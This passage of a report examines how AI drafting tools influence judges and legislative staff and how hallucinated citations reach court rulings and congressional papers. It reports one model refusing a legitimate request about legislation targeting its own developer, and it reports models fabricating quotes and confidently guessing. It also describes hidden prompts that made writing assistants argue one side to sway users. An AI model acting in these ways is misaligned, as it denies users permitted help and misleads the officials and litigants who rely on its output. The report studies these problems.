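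Judges who use AI drafts should be compared with judges who work without AI, who are also swayed by irrelevant factors. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study that found judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it had been expected to win. It also cites the well-known finding that parole boards grant fewer requests as a session goes on and more after a meal, along with a rebuttal that attributes much of that pattern to the order of the cases. A good draft might make judges more consistent, but it would do so by pulling them towards whatever the tool proposes, so the quality of the proposal would matter more.

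### Deference to a system that seems expert

Judges have had computer-generated risk scores for decades, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that these scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, with judges frequently overriding them. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised trials of the same pretrial score. The score had little effect on judges' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, but in Polk County, Iowa, decisions shifted towards both lenient and harsh conditions. In Virginia, judges who received a sentencing score tended to depart from it towards leniency for young defendants and towards severity for Black defendants.

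These results are evidence against the idea that judges simply follow a machine's recommendations. But ignoring a risk score takes a judge no extra work, while rejecting a finished draft order means that someone in chambers has to write another one. Unlike a score, a draft also includes pages of reasons.

The closest experiment to AI-assisted court work used law students. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built a tool for reviewing debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the creditor asks to win by default. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 such requests a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The tool assessed whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the evidence from the file. The researchers trained 66 students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to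 review cases with or without it. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a 6.0% relative gain) and 25.9% faster.

The students caught most of the tool's mistakes, but they followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. On whether the creditor had sued in time, students alone were right in 78% of cases, the tool alone in 87%, and students with the tool in 88%. For comparison, the court without the tool had granted every request in a random sample of 92, though the researchers found six with defects serious enough to bar judgment.

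Much of the benefit probably came from the tool's design, which linked each recommendation to a quoted passage. Checking a recommendation therefore took less work than finding the answer from scratch. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. A bench memo on whether a contract is unconscionable is closer to a free-form explanation, since no single quotation can settle the question. The tool ran on one developer's model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the researchers list technological lock-in as a problem they did not solve.

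Expertise helps people resist bad advice, but only partly. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with people recruited online. When the AI's suggested label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online participants 76%. People who saw no suggestion did significantly better on the same questions.

AI can also make good work worse when it is used for final revisions. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a study in which four University of Minnesota professors gave about 100 law students a sequence of research and writing tasks, some with AI and some without. Students who used AI to synthesise the legal materials did that task 50% to 70% better, and they kept an advantage in a later task without AI. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise a memo. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got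 worse. A chambers with able clerks should pay at least as much attention to that result as to the earlier gains.

Current models give readers good reason to be impressed, but they also make errors. Ho and Martin report that Justice Elena Kagan said Claude had done an "exceptional job" of analysing a difficult constitutional question. In their own test on *TikTok v. Garland*, a model answered a question about one precedent with arguments that the government's lawyer developed only after a judge had pressed him. In the same test, the model misread *Holder*, a key precedent on how far courts defer to Congress and the executive on national security, and reasoned from the fabricated holding.

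A judge who had seen the first answer would have had a reason to trust the second, which was just as fluent. The false premise came from the user. In chambers, it could come from a clerk's hurried prompt or a party's brief, and the model would turn it into a well-organised memo. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports that researchers who tested leading models on real appeal cases found them "significantly influenced" by the quality of the legal arguments. Good arguments influence judges too, and should, but a model's memo could present the better-funded side's framing as neutral analysis.

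### Sitting judges with an AI assistant in Pakistan

One large experiment gave sitting judges an AI drafting assistant to use in their ordinary work. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 got the chatbot and training to use it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course.

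Judges with the specific training submitted about 212 more prompts than the group without the chatbot, while those who took the general course submitted only about 25 more. Court records are available only by district, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. A district where 20% of judges were in the first wave of training resolved about 6.3% more cases than it would have with none. Appeals per resolved case did not rise.

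Judges asked for information about law or procedure in nearly 60% of the prompts. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already decided and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from the judge. A draft can influence the outcome most in this last group.

The experiment found that courts with trained judges resolved more cases, but it did not measure whether any party won or lost because of what the chatbot wrote. Appeals are a weak check, because a litigant may not have the money to appeal or may not notice a subtle slant. Reversals by higher courts would be a better check, but they take years. The experiment found no sign of more biased language about gender or religion in the opinions that judges submitted, but outcomes can change without a change in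 language.

A GPT model assessed quality by comparing each judge's opinions from before and after the experiment. It rated the later ones better in about 59% of comparisons for the trained group and 42% for the group without the chatbot. These ratings may be biased toward prose that GPT models had helped write. But two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample and agreed with the model 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other, so such a bias is less likely to explain the whole result.

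The judges using JudgeGPT could neither see nor edit its system prompt, which sensibly told the model to cite only the cases supplied to it. Academics and the judiciary's own academy controlled the prompt, but in a commercial product the vendor would control it.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Research on co-writing comes closer to measuring influence because it varies which side the model argues, though the participants are members of the public, not judges or legislative aides. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3 whenever they paused. A hidden prompt made the model argue to one group that social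 media was good and to the other that it was bad.

Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that its users argued its side. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the average post moved by 0.29 points. Dividing this by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual posts varied, gives the effect size:

$$d = \frac{0.29}{0.58} = 0.5$$

Convenience explains part of the effect. The shift was 0.38 points among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the model's words.

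Participants' opinions also shifted, though less. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the assistant that favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's view said that its suggestions were unbalanced, and even among those who disagreed with it, only 30% said so.

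Later experiments have found the same pattern on more political questions. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which a biased autocomplete tool shifted users' attitudes towards its positions. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and warnings about bias did little to reduce it, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. If warnings work no better in offices, an on-screen notice telling aides to check for bias will not be enough.

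Autocomplete suggests a phrase or a sentence at a time, while a drafting tool for courts or legislatures can produce the whole document, which probably increases its influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which paragraph-long suggestions affected writers' opinions more than shorter ones did. AI text can also influence people who only read it. In an experiment with 2,004 people, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that readers' attitudes and policy preferences moved towards the stance of an AI summary, and that attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

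The effect should be weaker on officials than on the participants in these experiments. An aide who drafts a speech knows the member's position, and a judge hears each party point out the flaws in the other's case. The researchers also made their assistants far more one-sided than a commercial model is likely to be, with 86% of GPT-3's full-sentence suggestions supporting the intended view. The results show how a vendor could influence officials if its model leaned in one direction, but not how much any current product influences them.

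### Arguments and evidence missing from the memo

Careful readers can reject every bad idea in a draft and still be misled by what it omits. The participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could evaluate only the ideas an opinionated assistant showed them. A judge might likewise agree with every sentence of a memo that leaves out the best argument for the losing side.

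Claude Fable 5 used only the top ten results of each search when it wrote a memo on environmental review rules for Ho and Martin. They wanted to know whether commenters had objected that the agency lacked the legal authority to withdraw the rules, or that people had relied on them, and whether the agency had answered. The model read about 500,000 words, an average of fewer than six for each of the 88,800 comments. Ho and Martin point out that a model might search for comments by law professors but never for those by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. A judge who relied on the memo might then wrongly conclude that the agency had answered everything the law required it to answer.

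Tools built for courts have similar limits. JudgeGPT ranks passages from its 129,235 documents by keyword match and gives the model the top ten, so it can leave out a ruling that makes the same point in different words. The Los Angeles default-judgment tool retrieves four or ten pages for each question from files that average about 55 pages. Its makers say it rarely missed the relevant pages in the cases they used to develop it. These are reasonable engineering choices, since every search has to stop somewhere, but whoever makes them also decides, in a small way, what the judge will read.

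A model also tends to stick to the issues it is given. When Ho and Martin had one write questions that judges might ask at oral argument, it gave each issue about as much attention as the briefs did, whereas judges often use the hearing to probe what the parties avoided. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions*, Schlegel describes an AI tool that answered the question he gave it but missed that the case might be moot, meaning there might no longer be a live dispute to decide. An experienced law clerk looked beyond the assigned question and noticed the problem. Schlegel does not blame the tool, since he would not want legal software to go beyond its instructions.

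Human researchers miss things as well, sometimes more than software does. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer attached a 43-page list of federal offices whose heads the president could remove only for cause. Stanford's RegLab repeated the search with STARA, a system it built to survey statutes. In under an hour, STARA found 93% of the offices on Breyer's list and at least eight more that plausibly met his criteria. One was the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose removal protection the Supreme Court struck down about a decade after the dissent.

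The choice of vendor can determine whether such a search helps. Ho and Martin report that when asked to find every federal crime in the US Code, Westlaw's AI survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and made up 121. A chambers that used only the Westlaw tool would have had a long, official-looking list and no reason to suspect that provisions were missing. Incomplete searches are a general weakness of AI, but a court that can run the same search in a second product is much more likely to notice the omissions.

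The evidence on summaries is mixed. In *Law or Flaw*, Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026) randomly gave criminal justice undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it, and those with the summary could not answer questions about the case correctly or fully. In a 2024 experiment with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues found that one-sentence AI summaries of complaints changed no measure of performance, while highlighting passages in the complaint cut the time students took by 30% without any loss of quality. The difference between the studies makes sense because the law students had the whole document, while the undergraduates had only the summary. A judge who reads the memo and then the briefs is in the law students' position, but a judge with 2,000 cases a year may be tempted to read only the memo.

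### Asking a model what a word means

Judges sometimes ask a model directly about a point of law. When a statute or contract doesn't define a word, American courts usually give it its ordinary meaning, which they have traditionally looked up in dictionaries. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, tried language models. The question in one was whether "landscaping" in an insurance contract covered installing an in-ground trampoline. The question in the other was whether robbers who threaten people at gunpoint have "physically restrained" them, which would allow a longer sentence.

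Newsom argues that models' answers might predict how ordinary people use a word because the models have learned from an enormous amount of everyday writing. A dictionary defines "landscaping" only in general terms and leaves the judge to decide whether the trampoline counts, while a model can answer that specific question.

Some evidence supports him. Ho and Martin cite an experiment that asked lawyers, non-lawyers and models about phrases from real cases. The models did about as well as judges at predicting the meaning that most people agreed on. *Generative Gap Filling* also cites several recent papers in which models accurately simulated human answers to legal tasks. But judges most need help when there is no clear consensus, which is also when a test that rewards agreement with the consensus is hardest to pass. If ordinary readers split 55 to 45 over whether a gun restrains a person physically,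 the most useful fact for a judge is that the phrase is ambiguous, and a model that picks the majority reading and explains it confidently leaves that out.

Ho and Martin cite other research that found the models' judgments about ordinary meaning extremely sensitive to the exact wording of the prompt. For example, a judge could reasonably ask whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, or whether landscaping includes permanent changes to a back garden, and the two questions may get different answers. A lawyer could try 20 versions and put only the most helpful answer in a brief. A judge with a tentative view could unintentionally word the question to favor it. Judges could reduce this problem by fixing several wordings in advance and publishing all the answers.

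Curl and colleagues object to the practice more fundamentally. After its first stage of training, a model only continues text. Asked "What is landscaping?", it might reply with more questions, such as "What is hiking?" The developer then has to train it to give helpful answers, which deliberately moves it away from ordinary usage. The answer a judge sees therefore reflects the developer's choices as well as how the public uses words. Curl and colleagues compare this to a law clerk who takes instructions from OpenAI.

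They also tested whether a company's interests could affect its model's answers. OpenAI's o3-mini refused to give examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI. When they asked about Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. The result is suggestive, but it comes from one exchange with a model that OpenAI has long since surpassed, and it concerned legislation, not the meaning of a word.

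Dictionaries reflect their editors' choices too, and private companies publish most of them. Curl and colleagues reply that judges will defer more to a model because it answers the precise question in the case. Unlike a printed dictionary, which both parties can open to the same page, a commercial model can also change between the brief and the ruling, and the losing party may be unable to reproduce its answer. This objection holds even if the developer has no interest in the case and the model predicts ordinary usage well.

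Judges disagree about how much weight an AI model's answers deserve. In *Ross v. United States*, three judges on the District of Columbia's highest court took three different positions. Judge Vijay Shanker, writing for the court, rejected ChatGPT as a reliable guide to common knowledge. Judge Joshua Deahl used its answers to support his dissent. Judge John Howard agreed with the court's result but was optimistic about judicial uses of AI if courts dealt with security and privacy.

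The sceptics have the better argument when a model's answer would be used as evidence of what a text means. A judge does much less harm by using a model to collect possible readings or historical examples and then checking them, a use that Curl and colleagues accept.

### A progressive tilt in the Congressional Record

Legislatures publish so much text that researchers can look for a model's influence in it. Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of every bill from the last two Congresses through Pangram's detector for AI-written text. In the most recent three months he studied, it flagged 25% of the documents submitted to the Record as AI-generated, most of them ceremonial. The detector classed about 26% of "extensions of remarks", the written additions in which members congratulate constituents or comment on events, as largely AI-written, but only 3% of floor speeches.

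Decker then had Claude rate how partisan the texts were and how liberal or conservative they were on economic issues, social issues, spending and the scope of the federal government. Within both parties, the AI-written texts were more socially progressive, even after he adjusted for each member's ideology. The difference was about 30% of the gap between the parties. He found a smaller tilt in bills, but it seemed to come from resolutions, which often express a sentiment and make no law, and he found no effect on substantive legislation.

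Detection errors are unlikely to explain the 25%. If Pangram detected all AI text but wrongly flagged 1% of human documents, the true share would still be about 24%. Errors could matter more for the progressive tilt. If Pangram misclassified some human prose more often, such as polished, inclusive tributes, it would count progressive-sounding texts as AI-written even though no model had influenced them.

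The scoring raises a similar problem, because Claude may confuse the style of AI prose with its politics. Decker found that AI-written speeches use "we" more often than "I" and refer less to specific bills, and Claude may read such language as socially progressive whatever the member's position. Claude's ratings matched established measures of members' ideology and usually identified a speaker's party, which shows that it can tell liberal texts from conservative ones but not that it can separate style from politics. Human raters who did not know which texts came from AI could test this.

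The study's biggest weakness is that offices choose when to use AI. An aide may use ChatGPT for a tribute to a women's shelter but write a speech on border security without it. Adjusting for the member's ideology doesn't remove this difference, because both texts come from the same member. In its comment on the study, POPVOX Foundation suggested another distortion, which is that aides will write some partisan texts without the House's Copilot if it blocks political requests. Decker acknowledges that offices' choices about when to use AI may account for part of the result, though he also attributes it to the AI companies' style. An experiment in which aides drafted the same remarks with and without AI would help separate the two explanations.

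Even if the tilt is real, the study does not show which vendor's model caused it, because it reports only whether the detector flagged a text, not whether ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude wrote it. House offices bought mostly ChatGPT with their own budgets, but several models may share the same style, in which case switching vendors would not remove the tilt.

Decker's post is a first pass at a paper, and he has already withdrawn one result. He had reported that staff who changed jobs carried their AI habits to their new offices, but because of a statistical error, his analysis didn't account for the general rise in AI use. The effect disappeared when he corrected the error, though the post's introduction still states the original claim. The correction doesn't directly affect the ideology results, but it is a reason to wait for the full paper before relying on the 30% figure.

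The finding on substantive bills is reassuring about broad ideology but less informative about details. Five general ratings would probably not reflect a shorter filing deadline, a looser definition or an exemption for one industry, and such small changes can matter a great deal to the people a law affects.

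## How AI errors get into filings, rulings and legislative papers

Factual errors are easier to trace than a slant, because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. A model's error ends up in an official text only if it gets past the drafter, the reviewer and the official who signs. Once the text is public, other people may rely on it. In the best-documented cases, someone in the office skipped a check and an outsider found the mistake.

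### Why models invent citations

Wu's *Federal judges using AI filed court orders with false quotes, fake names* traces such errors to language models' reliance on prediction. Nothing in that process checks whether the result is true. Legal citations make the problem worse because they follow a strict pattern of party names, a volume number, a page, a court and a year. A model that has learned the pattern can produce a new citation that looks correct but refers to no real case. A false statement, quotation or citation that a model presents as real is called a hallucination.

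Asking the same model to check its own work may not help. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

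Legal research products try to prevent this by searching a database for passages from real cases or statutes, giving them to the model and telling it to answer from them. The model can then copy a genuine citation, which makes it less likely to invent one. But the search may return the wrong document, and the model may misread the right one, for example by reporting the losing side's argument as the court's decision. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's AI survey tool to compare several states' open meeting laws. For Pennsylvania, it instead analysed a law on funding municipal pensions. That law exists, so a clerk who checked only whether the citation was genuine would have found nothing wrong.

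### Error rates by product

How often this happens depends on the product. In the best-known evaluation, which Ho co-wrote, leading AI legal research products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Those products have since changed, so the range is a poor guide to current tools, but the results refuted the claim that searching a database would eliminate invented authorities.

Later comparisons by Ho and Martin's group are also unflattering to the two big legal publishers. One of them tested how well different tools classified state unemployment insurance provisions. It used a standard score called F1, which combines precision ($P$, the share of the tool's findings that are correct) with recall ($R$, the share of correct answers that the tool finds):

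$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A tool gets an F1 score of 0.67 if it makes no false claims but finds only half of the provisions, or if it finds them all but adds an equal number of false ones. Westlaw's and Lexis's AI tools scored 4% to 39% worse than standard systems that combine search with a language model.

In the open meetings test, Claude Fable 5 gave a substantially more complete and accurate answer than Westlaw's tool for at least seven of ten states. Westlaw's tool gave no answer for Tennessee, while Claude found the state's open meetings act but missed its penalties. The test used a single query, and Ho and Martin caution that products vary and change fast. Courts have few other figures to consult because LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters opted out of other efforts to compare providers.

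General models differ widely in how often they guess, instead of declining, on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, reported rates from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in its results from October and November 2026.

The test measures factual knowledge, not legal work, and a high rate does not mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59% of the other ten gives about six wrong answers. One that gets 50 right and guesses on 4% of the rest gives two. Guessing still matters in chambers, because a clerk who sees that the model has no answer will look the point up, while a confident guess may stay in the draft.

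Human experts are not a perfect standard either. Ho and Martin describe a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in roughly 75% of comparisons. The professors rated 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with nearly 40% of one professor's answers.

### Counting the errors that courts notice

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main public record of these errors in court. His database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database held 2,184 decisions on October 10, 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed a download of it.

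| Who relied on the false material | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers, including government lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Judges, experts, prosecutors and others | about 20 | about 1% |

Vaquill gives no separate figure for judges, some of whom may be counted in the lawyers' row because it includes entries that name more than one type of person. There is no comparable breakdown for cases outside the United States, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most entries worldwide involve people representing themselves.

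The count has grown fast. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported an earlier tally of 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

It is tempting to read these numbers as an error rate, but they are only the last link in a chain:

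$$D = N \times e \times c \times w$$

Here $D$ is the number of decisions in the database, $N$ is the number of court documents that people wrote with AI, $e$ is the share that contain a hallucination, $c$ is the share of those that someone catches, and $w$ is the share of those caught that a court writes about and Charlotin hears of. Only $D$ is known, so the fifteenfold rise in 2025 could mean that more lawyers were using AI, that their opponents had started checking every citation, or that judges were more willing to write about what they found. The models could even have become more accurate that year.

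Charlotin says his count does not cover all fake citations. He relies partly on readers to send him cases, and other collectors get different totals. He had 59 British cases in June 2026 (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A separate British tracker, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 by late October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. There is no official American figure to compare with these totals. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it did not systematically track judges' responses to AI problems in court filings.

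The small number of judges in the database is especially hard to interpret. Opposing lawyers are paid to find faults in a brief before the court relies on it. Nobody outside the court checks a ruling this way until it has taken effect, and the winning side has little reason to complain about it. The judge also decides whether to write anything about the mistake. So $c$ and $w$ are probably lower for rulings than for briefs, and the database may understate judges' errors more than lawyers'.

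The database also cannot be used to rank vendors, because 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". ChatGPT is named most often, in about 57 entries, but it is also very widely used. Roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw, Lexis or CoCounsel. A lawyer in one of these cases, *Farris*, admitted to using CoCounsel, and a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

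### The Neals and Wingate orders

On July 23, 2025, two federal judges in different states withdrew rulings that contained false statements. Neither said at the time that anyone had used AI. Both confirmed it in October, after Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask them.

On June 30, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion that allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to go ahead. In his letter of explanation, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to do legal research for the opinion. The intern had no permission, told nobody and broke a chambers policy that Neals had until then given his staff only by word of mouth. Opinions in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software, but this early draft reached the public docket without any of that.

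Neals's opinion got three earlier cases badly wrong, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. For example, it said the court in *Dang v. Amarin* had applied a doctrine under which judges assume that executives know about problems with their company's main product. That court had rejected the argument and dismissed the lawsuit. All three cases had ended in dismissal, but the opinion cited them to support its decision to let a lawsuit continue. That pattern would fit a model that had been asked to find support for a conclusion, though nobody has published the intern's prompts.

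The opinion also contained invented quotations, several attributed to real court decisions and two to the company, including a claim that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Wu writes that CorMedix's lawyers also complained of fabricated cases, but Above the Law's *Federal Judge Pulls Opinion With Fake Quotes* found no sign of any. If the cases were all real, anyone who checked only that they existed would have missed most of the errors.

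Before Neals withdrew the opinion, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, in the same federal district submitted it as supporting authority. Opposing lawyers objected in July that the opinion contained "pervasive and material inaccuracies", and the shareholders' lawyers later said they would withdraw it. On July 22, CorMedix's lawyer listed the errors in a letter to Neals and mentioned the Outlook dispute, as excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) show. Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, just over three weeks after issuing it.

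Neals issued a replacement opinion (2025) on August 19 that reached the same result. A footnote in it states that the court had inadvertently issued a preliminary draft, so Senator Grassley was wrong to complain in his letter to Neals (2025) that the new opinion did not mention the old one. However, the footnote does not mention AI or the errors.

Neals has since written a policy that bars clerks and interns from using generative AI for research or drafting, but he distinguishes this from using ordinary research tools with built-in AI that users cannot avoid. Such a ban keeps ChatGPT out of chambers and makes clerks more reliant on the AI of whichever legal publisher the court already pays.

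The second order, issued on July 20 by Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes and certain teaching about race and gender in public schools. Wingate (2025) explained in his letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and chatbot service, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case docket.

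The order named people and groups who had nothing to do with the case, including a college sorority and a Mississippi parent. It cited sworn declarations by four people who did not appear in the record, and it quoted words that were not in the state law. It also said that staff at Jackson State University had been told not to discuss gender theory, a claim that neither the complaint nor the evidence supported, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*.

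Mississippi's attorney general, who was defending the law, pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate signed a replacement order on July 22, but it kept the original's July 20 filing stamp. By then, the attorney general's office said, numerous press reports had repeated the false passages. The office asked Wingate to put the first version back on the docket and explain what had happened. He refused, called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. Senator Grassley's letter to Wingate (2025) contrasted this with another case assigned to Wingate, in which a magistrate judge had required a lawyer to explain under oath how false citations had got into a brief.

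Like Neals, Wingate wrote that an early draft had reached the docket without review. He now has a second law clerk check every draft independently before he sees it, and his staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. The printouts would have done little to catch the known errors in this order, which concerned parties, declarations and the text of a statute. A clerk could have found those only by comparing the draft with the case file and the statute.

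Both judges blamed the posting of the wrong draft, but neither explained in their letter how an unreviewed draft was issued as a court order. A stricter filing procedure would solve much of the problem if someone uploaded the wrong file. But if the judges approved the drafts without reading them carefully, as Grassley's criticism implies, another round of review by clerks would not fix the main weakness.

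In a floor speech published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley also noted that both cases involved sophisticated parties with the resources to push back. He feared that with a poor or self-represented litigant, "the truth may never have come to light". Above the Law mentions a Georgia incident that gives his fear some support. A judge there signed an order based on fake cases, and the order stood until it reached an appeals court.

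### An annulled conviction in Argentina

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The written judgment included a sentence offering the judge a re-edited "point IV", without citations and ready to copy and paste. He had evidently copied it from a chatbot along with the text he wanted.

The defence had appealed on other grounds, and the appeal judges noticed the sentence themselves while reading the ruling, according to Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025). In point IV, an important part of the judgment, the judge rejected the defence's objections to security camera footage and to an expert's comparison of the footage with the defendant, his clothes and his car. Carina Estefanía, who wrote the leading opinion, concluded that the judge had supervised the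 chatbot poorly, if at all, and had probably delegated the decision to it. Nobody knew which tool he had used or what he had asked it. In October 2025 the court annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial.

Chubut's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, reversed that decision on March 13, 2026, in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. It held that an appeal court should examine a judge's reasons, not the tools used to arrive at them. The province's rules on AI are binding, but breaking them voids a judgment only if there is a substantial violation of constitutional guarantees or concrete harm to a party. The court sent the case back to a new panel to decide the defence's original complaints about the evidence and the sentence.

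The higher court's test works well for an invented case or a false fact, because a defendant can point to the error in the text and show the harm it did. It offers less protection if a model's slant influenced how the judge weighed the evidence. The defendant would have to prove that harm without seeing the prompt or the model's answer, because the court also held that deliberations are secret and that judges need not account for the materials they use in them.

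In *Copiar y pegar*, Giammalva Bonfigli compares the first Esquel ruling with a 2024 decision by Colombia's Constitutional Court, which accepted judges' use of generative AI under certain conditions.

### A chatbot's reply in a defence bill

A similar slip occurred in the US Congress in the summer of 2026. The office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary whose first line was gibberish ending in a timestamp and the words "Claude responded:". One of her aides had pasted in the chatbot's answer without removing the label, The Washington Post reports, and a screenshot soon spread on social media. Luna was untroubled. "Most staff use it," she wrote, and the aide had broken no House rule.

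The mistake did little damage because a summary has no legal force. But members had filed hundreds of amendments to the bill, and a busy office may read only an amendment's summary. The garbled line also included a claim that something was identical to a numbered bill from the previous Congress. Such claims need checking, since congressional staff told the Post that their AI tools occasionally invent bills.

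In Esquel and in Luna's office, leftover chatbot text revealed the use of AI. Estefanía wrote that without the stray sentence, her court would never have discovered that the judge had used AI. A fluent summary that misdescribed Luna's amendment would have been more harmful than the gibberish and much less likely to attract attention. Legislatures are less able than courts to catch such errors, because they have no opposing lawyers whose clients could lose money or liberty if a summary is wrong.

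### What a second vendor would have caught

None of the errors in these official texts happened because an office was locked in to one company. Neals's intern used ChatGPT against the rules, Wingate's clerk used Perplexity, Luna's aide preferred Claude, and the tool in Esquel is unknown. Both federal judges' chambers also had cite-checking software with its vendor's own AI, but neither draft went through it.

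| Failure | Would a second vendor's tool help? | Human check that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case, as in *Mata* | Yes, if it searches real case law | Look the case up |
| Real case with a false quotation or outcome, as in Neals's opinion | Sometimes | Read the decision |
| Invented parties and declarations, as in Wingate's order | Only if it has the case file | Compare the draft with the docket |
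| Wrong or missing statute, as in Westlaw's survey | Often | Search each state's code separately |
| Leftover chatbot text, as in Esquel and Luna's office | It could, but nobody needs one | Proofread the page |
| Draft issued before review | No | Control who can file, and require sign-off |

Using a second AI tool to check the first helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose one product makes a false statement in 20% of its answers, and a second product misses a fifth of those errors. Then 4% of the answers would contain an uncaught error. If both products run on the same developer's model, they may well miss the same errors, and the figure could be much closer to 20%.

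Using a second product to check the first saves the most work on surveys of the law, such as the list of federal crimes that Westlaw's tool got so wrong, because these take the longest to check by hand. A clerk can read three cited cases in an afternoon, but government lawyers who once tried to count the federal crimes had only a rough guess after two years.

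## Why one shared model makes errors harder to correct

Other people can still correct a mistake that gets past everyone in one judge's chambers. The losing party's lawyer can attack the reasoning on appeal, and a judge on the appeal panel can dissent. A court elsewhere may read the same statute differently, and higher courts can then see that at least one court is wrong. Conflicts between federal appeals courts are one of the main reasons the US Supreme Court agrees to hear a case. Committee staff, legislative counsel, the other party and usually a second chamber check bills in a similar way, and a state can watch how a law works in a neighboring state before copying it.

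An opposing lawyer, a judge or a second legislative chamber can catch an error because each might reach a different answer. If the lawyers on both sides ask one model what a statute means, and the judge's bench memo comes from the same model, all three may start with the same misreading. Two chambers of a legislature could likewise approve a faulty definition because both relied on the same model's summary of the bill.

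Courts that all use the same product will share errors, even if each could switch tomorrow. This risk differs slightly from single-vendor dependence, because a court locked in to a tool that no other court uses may repeat its own errors but does not share them with other courts.

### One hundred courtrooms

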